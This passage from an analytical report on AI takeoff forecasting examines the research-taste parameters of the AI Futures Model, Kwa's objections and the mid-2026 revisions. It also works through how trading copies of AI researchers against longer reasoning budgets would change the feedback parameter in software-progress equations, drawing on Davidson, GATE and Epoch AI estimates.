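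The forecasters set m indirectly, by choosing the 3.7 and a "taste slope". Eli Lifland's central value for the slope was 2.1, but its unit is easy to misread. The published m of 0.248 corresponds to a slope of about 0.41 standard deviations per doubling of effective compute, or 1.35 per tenfold increase. A slope of 2.1 standard deviations per doubling would make m about 1.3, five times the published value. Even 2.1 per tenfold increase would make m 0.39, still above the published value.

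These figures match a slope of 2.1 if the slope is measured over about 1.6 OOMs of effective compute. That is roughly how much the forecasters think effective compute grows in a year, since they put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, released almost two and a half years apart, at 4 OOMs. The slope is therefore best understood as standard deviations per year of progress at recent rates, assuming that the published m comes from the same central values. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a similar figure for professional skill in general, about 1.2 standard deviations per OOM.

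The evidence for the slope is indirect. The forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures and assumed that research taste would behave similarly. AI may improve more slowly at choosing experiments, because the feedback takes longer to arrive and is harder to score than on most tests. This assumption matters because the slope has a very large effect on the forecast time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence.

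The model calculates the company's overall taste as the mean across its researchers, with the AI's judgement replacing that of anyone it surpasses. In illustrative calculations from the human distribution, an AI with the median researcher's taste raises the company average by only about 12%, because it replaces only the weaker half. At one standard deviation above the median the gain is about 46%, and at the 99.9th percentile the company's taste is 3.4 times what it was with humans alone. From then on, company taste rises in proportion to AI taste.

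The AI Futures Model averages research taste across those choosing experiments, so once AI systems have replaced the humans, adding more equally good systems doesn't improve taste. More copies help only by adding coding labour. The third calculation in AI 2027 included an improvement in taste by a factor of 2 to 8 from the quantity of AI researchers, but the newer model has no equivalent.

### The taste-only singularity

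The AI Futures Project asks whether better taste could sustain an acceleration by itself, after AI has taken over all the research. It calls this a "taste-only singularity". Suppose that the company gains no more compute and that coding labour adds nothing further. X is then constant, effective compute rises only as fast as software does, and T is proportional to S^m. Substituting this into the law of motion gives

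growth rate of S = constant × S^m × S^(−β) = constant × S^(m−β)

Software progress accelerates if m is larger than β, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This condition has the same form as the one for copies, with m replacing the parallel exponent p, and the feedback parameter is r = m/β.

In the median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so r is about 0.79, which is too low for taste alone to sustain an acceleration. The project reports that each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. Research speed doubles only when taste does, which takes about four doublings of software, so each doubling of software takes only about 5% longer than the one before.

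These are central values of wide distributions. Under Lifland's parameters, m exceeds β in 38% of simulations. In 17%, the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027, where each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last, corresponding to an r of about 2. Davidson and Houlden's own model gives a similar probability, roughly 20%, that the explosion is faster than the AI 2027 median. The AI Futures Project attributes its less aggressive result mostly to a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste.

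Progress can still be very fast when m is below β, because the full model lets the company buy more hardware. Extra compute pays for more experiments and also trains models with better taste. If compute grows steadily and coding labour has reached its ceiling, software growth settles at

(m + 0.65) / (β − m) × growth rate of compute

where 0.65 is the exponent that the model applies to experiment compute. With the median values, software would eventually double about 13 times for every doubling of compute. This illustration assumes that training and experiment compute grow together, and it leaves out the limits on taste that the model includes. The result is also fragile because β and m are so close. If β were 0.4, software would double about 6 times for every doubling of compute instead.

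The simulations therefore include many rapid takeoffs without a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's parameters, superintelligence arrives within one year of an Automated Coder in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%. Lifland's overall forecasts are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design and production and wider automation of the economy. In other runs the acceleration stops, and the company has to wait for much more hardware.

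### Objections to the taste equations

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, questioned several parts of the model after discussing it with its developers. One was the averaging of taste across the company, which means that the top 0.3% of researchers, with a taste of 3.7, contribute only about 1% of the company's total. Kwa thinks they matter much more because they set research directions that everyone else follows.

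The forecasters largely agreed. They had planned to replace the mean with another rule but ran out of time. They thought a more faithful version would be complicated because it would have to give each person and AI system a separate budget for experiments. They added that the model leaves out any benefit from combining human and AI judgement.

The averaging rule mainly affects the period before full automation. If a few outstanding people already determine which experiments the company runs, an AI that matches them would improve the company's choices very little, whereas under the mean rule those choices would become 3.4 times as good. Early AI systems with average taste would also help less in that case than the model predicts. Once AI makes all the decisions, every researcher has the same taste, so the choice of average no longer matters. The singularity condition is the same under either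 rule.

Kwa also doubts that the human scale holds far above the human range. On that scale, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's, and Kwa has "no idea" whether that is realistic. With the December values, an AI would reach that level after about 7 OOMs of effective compute growth past the median researcher's level, so the question matters for any long takeoff.

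The forecasters replied that the model includes limits on taste, which make taste grow more slowly at high levels than it would under the simple formula. For the human range, their survey of 12 people suggests that a standard deviation near the top of the distribution is worth about as much as one closer to the middle. The ratio of the two was 1.01 or 0.95, depending on how many researchers they assumed the top researcher was drawn from. They warned against trusting such a small survey. It gives some support to the lognormal shape for humans, but it can't show how much better an AI far beyond the best human would be.

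The equation for experiment throughput raises a similar problem, since the forecasters estimated it by asking what would happen if human researchers had ten times as much compute or unlimited coding help. Kwa pointed out that superhuman researchers might learn to get the same information from smaller experiments, or coordinate better than people do, which would make progress faster than the equation implies. The forecasters agreed that the discount for parallel work should ideally differ between AI and human labour.

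Kwa suggested that coding and research taste might be two ends of a continuous range of tasks, from small to large. Kwa's own model, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), does not separate them. If Kwa is right, the two skills should improve together more closely than the AI Futures Model assumes, and research could be automated soon after coding.

### The 2026 revisions

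In mid-2026, the forecasters revised the taste parameters after seeing early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste, since published as TasteVal. Lifland raised the slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and the ratio of top to median taste from 3.7 to 4. Brendan Halstead chose a slope of 2.69 and a ratio of 4.35. Daniel Kokotajlo kept a slope of 3 and a ratio of 4.

Even small changes like these could matter, because m depends on both numbers and was already close to β. The table shows how the changes would affect the median case if β stayed at 0.315 and each unit of the slope still covered the same growth in effective compute. The first row uses the published exponents, and the others are illustrative calculations. The forecasters' results may differ because they can choose different values for the other parameters.

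| Taste parameters | Slope | Top-to-median ratio | m | r = m/β | Length of each doubling of taste relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 121% |
| Lifland, mid-2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 107% |
| Halstead, mid-2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 1.13 | 92% |
| Kokotajlo, mid-2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 1.19 | 89% |

Lifland's revision moves the central case about 60% of the way to the threshold, and the other two sets of parameters exceed it. Forecasters who use the same equations and have seen similar evidence can therefore disagree about whether taste alone would sustain acceleration. A better measurement of how quickly AI taste improves would do more to settle this than a more detailed model of coding.

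Another revision slows the takeoff. The December version let each software improvement raise the AI's abilities immediately, even though many help only once the company has trained a new model with them. The mid-2026 version simulates these training runs. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, because a company that finds a better algorithm keeps using its existing AI researchers until the next model is ready. Davidson and Houlden had found that allowing for retraining made little difference in their model.

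### What longer reasoning would change

The AI Futures Model represents researcher quality with a variable, research taste, that Davidson and Houlden's model lacks. But the company can raise AI taste only by increasing effective training compute, through better software or larger training runs. The equation for taste does not include the inference compute spent on each decision.

Suppose a company could improve its AI researchers' taste by one standard deviation by letting them reason ten times as long about which experiment to run. Because taste multiplies throughput, research would go about 50% faster, less whatever the company lost by taking compute from other uses. In the model, the company can't make this trade. It has to wait until effective compute has grown about 5.5-fold, which brings the same improvement in taste. (The gain of one standard deviation is an assumption chosen for illustration.)

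The model divides compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running automated coders. The milestone definitions also require an Automated Coder to do its work with 5% of the company's compute, and a Superhuman AI Researcher to match the best human's taste with 1%. These limits determine whether a system has reached a milestone, but they don't represent a company using 10% of its compute to get better taste.

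Kwa asked why the model doesn't let the company divide its compute in the most productive way. The forecasters had considered this but expected it to affect the results less than other improvements would. They were also unsure what "optimal" should mean. A company that wanted the best model on a certain date would use all its compute for experiments at first and then switch entirely to training, which is unrealistic. One forecaster suggested checking whether an extra unit of compute would add as much to productivity when used for experiments as when used for automated coders. The two gains should be equal if the company divides its compute well, but the forecaster expected them to be unequal in the model.

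Longer reasoning can still affect the model through its data. The December version used METR's time horizons, which measure how long people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete, to estimate growth in effective compute. If newer AI systems complete longer tasks partly because they reason for longer, the model attributes some of that gain to effective compute. Adding a separate reasoning term would then count that part of the gain twice, as in Davidson and Houlden's model.

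When a reader raised the cost of inference, one of the forecasters argued that this effect is small. On METR's tests, GPT-4o levelled off at tasks of about 10 minutes as inference compute increased, while GPT-5 exceeded two hours at its highest token budget. No practical amount of extra inference could have closed that gap, so most of the improvement had to come from better training. The forecaster would assume slower underlying progress if inference had produced most of the gains.

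This is good evidence that longer reasoning can't replace training on hard tasks, but weaker evidence that a takeoff model can leave reasoning out. GPT-4o was not trained to use long reasoning, while a company with automated researchers would be running models that were. The company would have to choose how long to let its best model think, and comparing an old model with a new one doesn't show how much the best model would gain from thinking longer. METR's tests also measure software work, so they provide little information about skill at choosing experiments.

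An earlier discussion, *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, connects taste to inference compute more directly. It considers whether AI could repeatedly improve its own research taste. One reply treats this improvement as a large increase in the productivity of each token, or each unit of thinking compute. On this view, the AI Futures Model describes how much more valuable a fixed amount of thinking becomes as models improve, and the reasoning budget would be a separate quantity.

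*Research is exploration*, a comment on the model, gives a reason why a larger reasoning budget might have limited effects. It describes taste as rules of thumb learned from past experiments, which become less reliable as research moves into unfamiliar territory. An AI could partly compensate by planning each experiment for longer. But the comment tentatively suggests that the benefit falls off sharply until new results arrive, because a researcher can learn only so much from existing evidence. If so, longer reasoning would be most useful just after an informative experiment, and AI researchers at a company short of experiment compute would soon run out of useful things to think about.

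## Adding a reasoning-budget term to the research equation

Neither Davidson and Houlden's model nor the AI Futures Model lets a company run fewer AI researchers so that each can think for longer. Two broader economic models come closer by letting a company make up for a smaller training run with more compute each time it runs the AI. However, this tradeoff determines which tasks AI can do, rather than how well it does research.

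### Trading training compute for runtime compute

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) forecasts how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. In its Full Takeoff Model, AI's abilities depend mainly on the effective compute in the largest training run, but a company can also make up for too little training by giving the model more time to think. In Davidson's example, a company makes up for a training run a tenth of the required size with 100 times as much thinking per task. The supporting evidence includes an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

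This exchange matters because runtime compute would be so abundant. Davidson's best guesses imply that a company able to train an AI for every cognitive task could run about 10 trillion copies of it, while only tens of thousands of people work on the software of leading AI systems. The company could therefore waste most of that capacity and still have a much larger workforce. Suppose its training run is still 100 times too small, but it has enough compute to run 100 billion copies of the fully trained AI. By letting the weaker model think for longer, the company might get the output of one billion of those copies, years before it could train the full AI.

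Davidson thinks that this could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, possibly more, and that including it brings the central forecast forward by about five years. The cap on the exchange ranks seventh among the parameters that affect takeoff speed.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected that Davidson's draft had the exchange switched off, even though the results were very sensitive to it and companies would almost certainly use it. Davidson had written that the evidence supported trading a few OOMs, while theory seemed to support trading almost without limit. The reviewer saw no conflict, because their own theoretical analysis allowed no more than about 3 OOMs. The reviewer also thought that getting a model to reason in steps was a qualitative advance that measures of algorithmic efficiency could not capture.

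Davidson's other inputs are now out of date. *Takeoff speeds update* raises the growth of effective compute from about 2.5x to about 12x a year and cuts the training requirement from 10^36 to about 10^32 operations. These changes move full automation to around 2030.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the world economy, states the exchange as an equation:

capability = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/z)

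The exponent z is the number of OOMs of inference compute that replace one OOM of training compute. (GATE writes it as m, which already stands for the taste exponent in the AI Futures Model.) Its default is 2, with a range from 1 to 4. The multiplier's maximum is 100,000 by default, with a range from 1,000 to 10 million. At these defaults, the maximum amount of reasoning is worth about 316 times as much training compute, or 2.5 OOMs. The largest training run at the start of the simulation is nearly 11 OOMs short of what GATE assumes full automation requires, so reasoning can close less than a quarter of the gap.

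The model then reduces the AI workforce to account for the compute this reasoning uses. It divides the runtime compute available for a task by the amount each "digital worker" needs. If the largest training run is a tenth of the size the task requires, each worker needs 10^z times as much compute. At the default value of z, this is 100 times as much, so the same hardware supports a hundredth as many workers.

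This is close to a choice between more researchers and longer reasoning, except that once the training run is large enough for a task, the multiplier for that task stays at 1 and further reasoning is wasted. That may suit a task such as reading printed characters, where the output is either right or wrong, but it suits research less well, because an AI that can already choose a sensible experiment might choose a much better one after more thought.

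GATE does not apply the exchange to AI research itself. Its equation for software progress uses dollars of research spending and has no separate variable for human or AI researchers, so longer reasoning can speed up research only by growing the economy that funds it. In Davidson's model, AI does contribute directly to research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists the inputs to software research as capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and general productivity, with no variable for how long an AI reasons about each decision.

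### How much training can reasoning replace?

GATE takes its exchange rate from a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson at Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique for trading training compute against inference compute can save about one OOM of either. The amount varies too much between techniques and tasks for a precise general figure. One technique is overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more data than would normally be efficient. This uses more compute in training but less each time the model runs. Sampling many answers and keeping the best saves training compute but requires more inference.

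Combining several techniques can extend the exchange further, though rarely beyond a few OOMs. GATE cites the same study for a range of 2 to 6 OOMs of extra inference, depending on the task. Sampling works especially well when a computer can check the answers, as when a program must pass a set of tests. No such check exists for choosing a research direction, which is a reason to expect a narrower range there.

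Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* gives an example of a more favourable exchange, in which a company uses 10^26 operations to train a model and another 10^26 to run it. The company can double its output by using a further 10^26 operations either to run twice as many copies or to train the model more. This exchange also holds only over a limited range, often a few OOMs, before returns diminish. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* equates one OOM of extra inference with 0.5 to 1 OOM of extra pre-training, which corresponds to a z between 1 and 2.

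*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), checked the rule of thumb against reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, one group of models needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude (MIRI gives 1.4).

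However, the compute used per token depends on the size of the model. If the weaker model had about a third as many parameters, as would be normal for a tenth of the training compute, it would use about a third as much compute per token. It would then need only about 4.6 times the inference compute, or 0.7 OOMs. OpenAI's maths result needs a similar correction, because a model 30 times larger also takes about 30 times as much compute to run. Sampling 100 answers from the small model would take only about three times as much compute as getting one from the large model. Both corrections lower the estimated compute needed for longer reasoning, but they depend on model sizes, which can't be worked out from the token counts.

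The best tradeoff between training and longer reasoning also depends on how often the company uses the model. The company trains the model once and can copy the result to every AI researcher, but longer reasoning uses extra compute for each decision. A company with millions of AI researchers therefore has a strong incentive to train better judgement into the model and save long reasoning for the most important decisions.

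### The equation with a reasoning budget

The following equation extends the usual law of motion with a choice between running more copies and giving each copy more reasoning. It is an illustration and is not part of any of these models.

Suppose a company has a fixed amount of inference hardware, K, for its AI researchers. Runtime efficiency, E, determines how many researchers with a baseline reasoning budget each unit of hardware can support. If the company multiplies the budget by b, it can run

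N = E × K / b

researchers. The pace of progress is then

growth rate of S = k × N^p × Q(b) × S^(−β)

Q(b) multiplies the pace of progress directly, as research taste does in the AI Futures Model. It represents the gain from better decisions and equals 1 at the baseline budget. The quality elasticity, θ, is the percentage rise in Q from a 1% larger budget. The modeller has to measure software at a fixed reasoning budget to avoid counting the same gain twice.

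In this equation, b = 10 always means ten times as much reasoning as the baseline, but that reasoning needs less hardware as E rises. This answers the objection that a company has to pay for long reasoning every time it is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds to a similar argument by Toby Ord. It agrees that inference is a cost per use, but points out that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly.

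The consequences depend on how the company uses its efficiency gains. For simplicity, suppose that when software improves by some factor, the compute needed to run the AI falls by the same factor, so E rises in proportion to S.

If the company keeps b fixed, the number of researchers rises in proportion to E. The growth rate of software is then proportional to E^p × S^(−β), or S^(p−β), and r = p/β. This is the standard model, in which every efficiency gain is used to run more copies.

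Now suppose that the company uses a share, s, of each proportional gain for reasoning. In symbols, b grows as E^s and N as E^(1−s). If s is one half and efficiency rises a hundredfold, for example, the company runs ten times as many researchers and gives each one ten times the reasoning budget. With a constant θ, efficiency enters the growth equation with the exponent

(1 − s) × p + s × θ

and r is this exponent divided by β. The table shows r for p = 0.3 and β = 0.25.

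| Quality elasticity θ | All gains go to copies (s = 0) | Even split (s = 0.5) | All gains go to reasoning (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

With the same hardware and the same difficulty of finding ideas, whether progress accelerates can therefore depend on how the company divides its capacity between running more agents and giving each a larger reasoning budget. If θ is 0.1, an even split turns a slight acceleration into a slowdown. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity. With that much growth, a company could run 4.6 times as many agents, or about 2.1 times as many with 2.1 times the reasoning budget each.

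A company would not choose an even split at random, though. Substituting N into the growth equation shows that the pace is proportional to

(E × K)^p × b^(θ−p)

If θ is larger than p and both are constant, a larger reasoning budget always helps more than the lost copies hurt. The company would cut its AI workforce to the smallest workable number and use all later efficiency gains for reasoning, so the exponent on efficiency would be θ. If θ is smaller than p, it would keep the smallest workable budget and use all later gains for copies, so the exponent would be p. When the company can choose freely and the elasticities are constant, the exponent is therefore the larger of p and θ.

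Whether θ exceeds p depends partly on how much research benefits from a better-trained model. Dividing the exponent for that benefit by z gives a rough value for θ. In the AI Futures Model's December 2025 version, taste rises as effective compute to the power 0.248, so θ is about 0.12 if one OOM of training is worth two of inference (z = 2) and about 0.25 if it is worth one (z = 1). Davidson and Houlden value a doubling of training efficiency at two doublings of copies. When p is 0.3, this implies an exponent of 0.6, which gives a θ of 0.3 if z is 2 and 0.6 if z is 1.

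These values range from well below Davidson and Houlden's p of 0.3 to twice that. At GATE's default of z = 2, their assumptions imply that θ and p are equal, so copies and reasoning would be equally good uses of compute. The exact match is a coincidence, because the assumptions are rounded guesses.

### When longer reasoning stops paying

If θ were constant and above p, a company with enough hardware for millions of researchers would run only a handful and let each one think almost indefinitely, which is absurd. More plausibly, θ falls as b grows, because the first hour of thought catches more mistakes than the hundredth.

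The company then does best by increasing b until θ(b) = p. At that point, a 1% larger budget improves decisions just enough to offset the loss of about 1% of the researchers. If b increases further, the loss outweighs the improvement.

Neither E nor K appears in this condition, so if software becomes twice as efficient, the best reasoning budget stays the same and the company runs twice as many researchers. Longer reasoning raises the level of progress, but efficiency still enters the growth equation with exponent p, and r is still p/β.

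A strict cap on useful reasoning, like the one in GATE, has the same effect. Suppose θ is 0.6 up to a budget 1,000 times the baseline and zero after that. With p at 0.3, the company would immediately raise the budget to the cap, making progress about 8 times faster. All later efficiency gains would still go to running more copies.

A simple formula for diminishing returns is

Q(b) = 1 + ln b

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each tenfold increase in the budget then adds the same amount to the quality multiplier, about 2.3. The elasticity is θ(b) = 1/(1 + ln b), which starts at 1 and falls. Setting it equal to 0.3 gives 1 + ln b = 3.33, so the best budget is about 10 times the baseline.

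At that budget, Q is about 3.3. The company runs a tenth as many researchers, which multiplies the pace by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5. Together these make progress about 1.7 times as fast as at the baseline. The next table repeats the calculation for the low, central and high values of p in Davidson and Houlden's model.

| p | Best reasoning budget | Gain from better decisions | Effect of fewer copies | Combined effect on pace |
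|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 290 × baseline | 6.7 × | 0.43 × | 2.8 × |
| 0.30 | 10 × baseline | 3.3 × | 0.50 × | 1.7 × |
| 0.60 | 1.9 × baseline | 1.7 × | 0.67 × | 1.1 × |

Halving p raises the best budget almost thirtyfold, because the company loses less by giving up copies. If extra copies eventually stopped helping, the best budget would keep rising. In the central case, any budget from 3 to 30 times the baseline gives at least 90% of the best pace, but at 1,000 times the baseline the whole gain disappears.

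The same formula changes the jump that Davidson and Houlden expect when AI takes over the research. Replacing 30 copies per human with three that reason ten times as long halved the calculated speed-up, from about 15 to 7.6, because quality did not count. With Q = 1 + ln b, the same trade raises it to about 25. (This assumes that a longer chain of reasoning does not delay the next experiment.)

After the jump, the gain shortens every stage of the takeoff by the same proportion. In the earlier example with p at 0.3 and β at 0.25, progress would become ten times faster in about 6 years instead of 10, but the ratio between one doubling time and the next would stay the same.

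All of this assumes that the company starts well below its best budget. The baseline is arbitrary, and a company that already gives its AI researchers the right amount of time to reason has nothing left to gain. If the historical data include its earlier gains from reasoning, a model's starting pace may already include them too. The formula also assumes large early gains, since a 1% increase in a small budget makes progress almost 1% faster.

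The move to a larger budget could mislead anyone trying to estimate r. If a company keeps the same number of AI researchers and uses a tenfold gain in efficiency to raise b from 1 to 10, the pace of research rises by a factor of about 3.3, ignoring the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The average exponent on efficiency during the move is about 0.52 instead of 0.3, which makes the apparent r about 2.1. Once the company reaches its best budget, r falls back to 1.2. It falls because the company has used up the gain from longer reasoning, not because the software has started getting harder to improve at a faster rate. AI developers have been increasing reasoning budgets since OpenAI's o1, so estimates from this period could include some of this temporary effect.

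### When better models gain more from reasoning

The best budget stays fixed only if Q depends on b alone. If better-trained models also make better use of long reasoning, software progress raises Q directly and strengthens the feedback.

The formula can allow for this by setting Q = 1 + a × ln b, where a measures how much a model gains from longer reasoning. Suppose p is still 0.3 and a starts at 1. If better training doubles a, the best budget rises from about 10 to 17 times the baseline, and the combined gain rises from 1.7 to 2.8. However large a becomes, the best budget never exceeds about 28 times the baseline. The extra progress therefore comes mostly from more productive reasoning per hour rather than from much longer reasoning.

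If each doubling of software raises a by 7%, the overall exponent on software initially rises from 0.30 to about 0.37. With β at 0.25, this raises r from 1.2 to about 1.5, and r approaches 1.6 as a grows. A small dependence on software can therefore change the shape of the takeoff more than a large one-off gain from reasoning.

The AI Futures Project's comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 at high token budgets is some evidence for such a dependence, but it does not isolate the effect, because GPT-5 was also better without long reasoning. Davidson's reviewer notes that transformers, the design behind current language models, improve faster with each increase in training compute than the older LSTM networks did, and infers that a better architecture can be worth more at a larger scale. The same may not be true of longer reasoning.

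Better models might instead gain less from extra reasoning, because a model with excellent judgement might see the right experiment almost immediately. In that case, a would fall as software improved, and r would be lower than in the standard model. GATE assumes neither effect, since its exchange rate and its cap on reasoning stay the same however capable the trained model becomes.

### The argument for fewer terms

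Adding Q(b) means choosing a formula for diminishing returns, a baseline and perhaps a rule for how both change with software. Existing models already have many uncertain parameters. Thomas Kwa's simpler model for METR, published in February 2026, uses 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33.

Kwa worried that a more detailed model could be overfitted, or too sensitive to choices that nobody can measure well. In the AI Futures Model, changing only the parameter for how quickly AI's time horizons accelerate could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Separating research taste from coding would add about six parameters. Kwa instead treats early research taste as a continuation of the planning that coding already requires, and leaves out the superhuman research taste that comes later.

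The simpler model is

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ describe the returns to labour and compute. People work only on the tasks that remain, so if AI can do three quarters of the work, each remaining task gets four times as much human effort. AI does its own share so quickly that it never holds up the rest. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Kwa put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026.

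The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have research output 300 to 3,000 times higher than at the start, even without fully automated coding or superhuman taste. The date of 99% automation depends mostly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much extra capability it takes to automate more tasks.

Longer reasoning would not change that date much either. AI labour does not appear in the growth equation, so extra copies and longer reasoning can help only by raising f. Suppose that the company gives its AI 100 times as much reasoning and that this is worth ten times as much effective compute, as GATE's default implies. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, f would rise from 50% to about 69%, and research would go about 11% faster. Even when AI does nearly all the tasks, the gain would be under 20%. (These figures are illustrations that combine the two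 models.)

This supports leaving the term out of a forecast of when AI will automate most research. However, the effect is small because the model always leaves some tasks to people, who limit the pace, and that limit is gone in a takeoff after full automation.

Kwa presents the model as a forecast of when an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, not of the takeoff from there to superintelligence. The model cannot produce faster-than-exponential growth unless its inputs also grow that quickly. In its parameter ranges, software progress speeds up research through automation with an exponent of at most 0.23, while β is at least 0.3. With constant human labour and compute, r would therefore be below 1 in every simulation, so the model cannot be used to test whether better research taste or longer reasoning would sustain an acceleration. Kwa also assumes that training and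 inference efficiency improve at the same rate, so the model does not cover cases where one outpaces the other.

The reasoning-budget equation gives a second reason to leave the term out, which also applies after full automation. If θ falls as b grows and the gains do not depend on software, a company that has reached its best budget stays there. Q is then constant, and a modeller can include it in k without changing r. A separate term is useful while companies are still increasing their budgets, or if better models keep getting more out of the same budget.

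## How many copies a better researcher is worth

A company that lets each of its AI researchers reason ten times as long can run only a tenth as many of them. Whether this speeds up research depends on how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. This number is the exchange rate between quality and copies. Davidson and Houlden need an exchange rate because their model counts every gain in capability as extra copies. Their estimate of the feedback parameter r rises or falls with the rate they choose.

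### The exchange-rate formula

Suppose that better researchers make progress x times as fast. Running n times as many ordinary researchers multiplies the pace by n^p, where p is the parallel exponent. The two changes are equally useful when n^p = x, so the exchange rate is

n = x^(1/p)

For example, on the AI Futures Project's scale, progress is proportional to research taste, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile of an AI company has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. The table shows the factor by which the number of median researchers would have to increase to match that advantage, for the low, central and high values of p in Davidson and Houlden's model. The last column shows how much a tenfold increase in the reasoning budget would have to improve decisions to make up for the lost copies. All the figures are illustrative and follow from the formula.

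| p | Copies worth as much as 3.7 times the taste | Improvement needed to justify ten times the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6,100 × | 1.4 × |
| 0.30 | 78 × | 2.0 × |
| 0.60 | 9 × | 4.0 × |

A company that gave each copy ten times as much reasoning could run only a tenth as many copies on the same compute. If the extra reasoning produced the full 3.7-fold improvement, that improvement would be worth 78 times as many copies with p at 0.3, so research would speed up. With p at 0.6, it would be worth only 9 times as many, and research would slow down slightly.

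Raising x to a large power also magnifies errors. An estimate of x that is 10% too high overstates the number of copies by 37% when p is 0.3, and by 89% when p is 0.15.

The evidence on p is thin. *Estimating Idea Production* cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort, possibly because research is hard to do in parallel. In an online discussion, Davidson favours about 0.4 for λ, the discount for parallel work, rather than the published model's 0.6, and mentions possible evidence for values as low as 0.2. If labour's share of research input stays at one half, a λ of 0.4 gives a p of 0.2, and the 3.7-fold advantage would be worth about 690 times as many copies. A λ of 0.2 gives a p of 0.1, and the advantage would be worth about 480,000 times as many.

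### Where the capability factor comes from

Davidson and Houlden arrive at their exchange rate differently. Their capability factor is the number of times the copies would have to double to match the benefit of one doubling of training efficiency, if the developer uses that gain to train a more capable model.

Eth and Davidson use ChatGPT to show why such gains are hard to measure. OpenAI made it by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold informative conversations and adding a simple interface, and there is no obvious way to measure that progress. Efficiency is easier to measure, because researchers can compare how much compute old and new systems need to reach the same performance.

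Davidson and Houlden calculate the factor as N + 0.5. N is the number of times a model's output per unit of runtime compute doubles when the developer doubles its training compute. The extra 0.5 represents runtime efficiency. A developer who doubles training compute normally makes the model about 1.4 times as large, so it needs about 1.4 times as much compute to run. A better algorithm can deliver the same capability without the larger model, and the runtime compute saved is worth half a doubling of copies.

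Their estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from human productivity studies correspond to N of about 1.2 and 2. These are close to the range of 1 to 2 that Davidson gives in the online discussion. Both estimates go back to an appendix to Davidson's 2023 takeoff report.

The most likely source of the 1.7 is *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), because the arithmetic matches. The study trained AI systems to play Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The systems could search through possible moves before playing, and the study compared the effects of training compute and search compute. With ten times as much training compute, a system needed about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well. A factor of 15 is 1.18 orders of magnitude (OOMs), which makes N about 1.2 and the capability factor about 1.7.

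This evidence is useful because nobody has to judge how many weak players equal a strong one. The better-trained system plays just as well on a fifteenth of the compute, so a developer can run fifteen equally strong copies on the compute that one copy of the other system uses. The exchange rate therefore does not depend on p. However, the saving ends once the system searches only a single position, because there is no search left to cut. For any one trained system, playing strength also follows an S-shaped curve as search increases, so a weak system cannot match a strong one by searching for long enough. And unlike a research programme, Hex has exact rules and a clear winner.

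The same calculation for language models gives a lower factor. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's comparison of reasoning models, those with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score on science questions. If an algorithmic improvement closed that gap without enlarging the model, the developer could run about 14 times as many copies at the same quality. That is 1.16 doublings of copies for each doubling of training efficiency. (The conversion is an illustration, and it relies on one test and a small number of models.)

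The human figure of 2.5 needs an additional step because productivity studies can measure how much more an abler person achieves, but not how much extra training compute would make an AI system abler by the same amount. Differences in human brain size are one possible way to link the two, though the result depends heavily on how the comparison treats training data. Davidson and Houlden reasonably trust the machine-learning experiments more, but even a small weight on the human studies raises the factor from 1.7 to 2.

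### Greenblatt's mix of copies, speed and ability

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research divides the gains from better software among copies, speed and ability instead of converting them all into one unit. He estimated in June 2025 that each tenfold increase in effective compute gives 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and about 1.2 standard deviations more ability within a profession. The estimate applies to software improvements made after AI has fully automated AI research. Greenblatt speculates that this is one of the best mixes available, though a developer could choose others.

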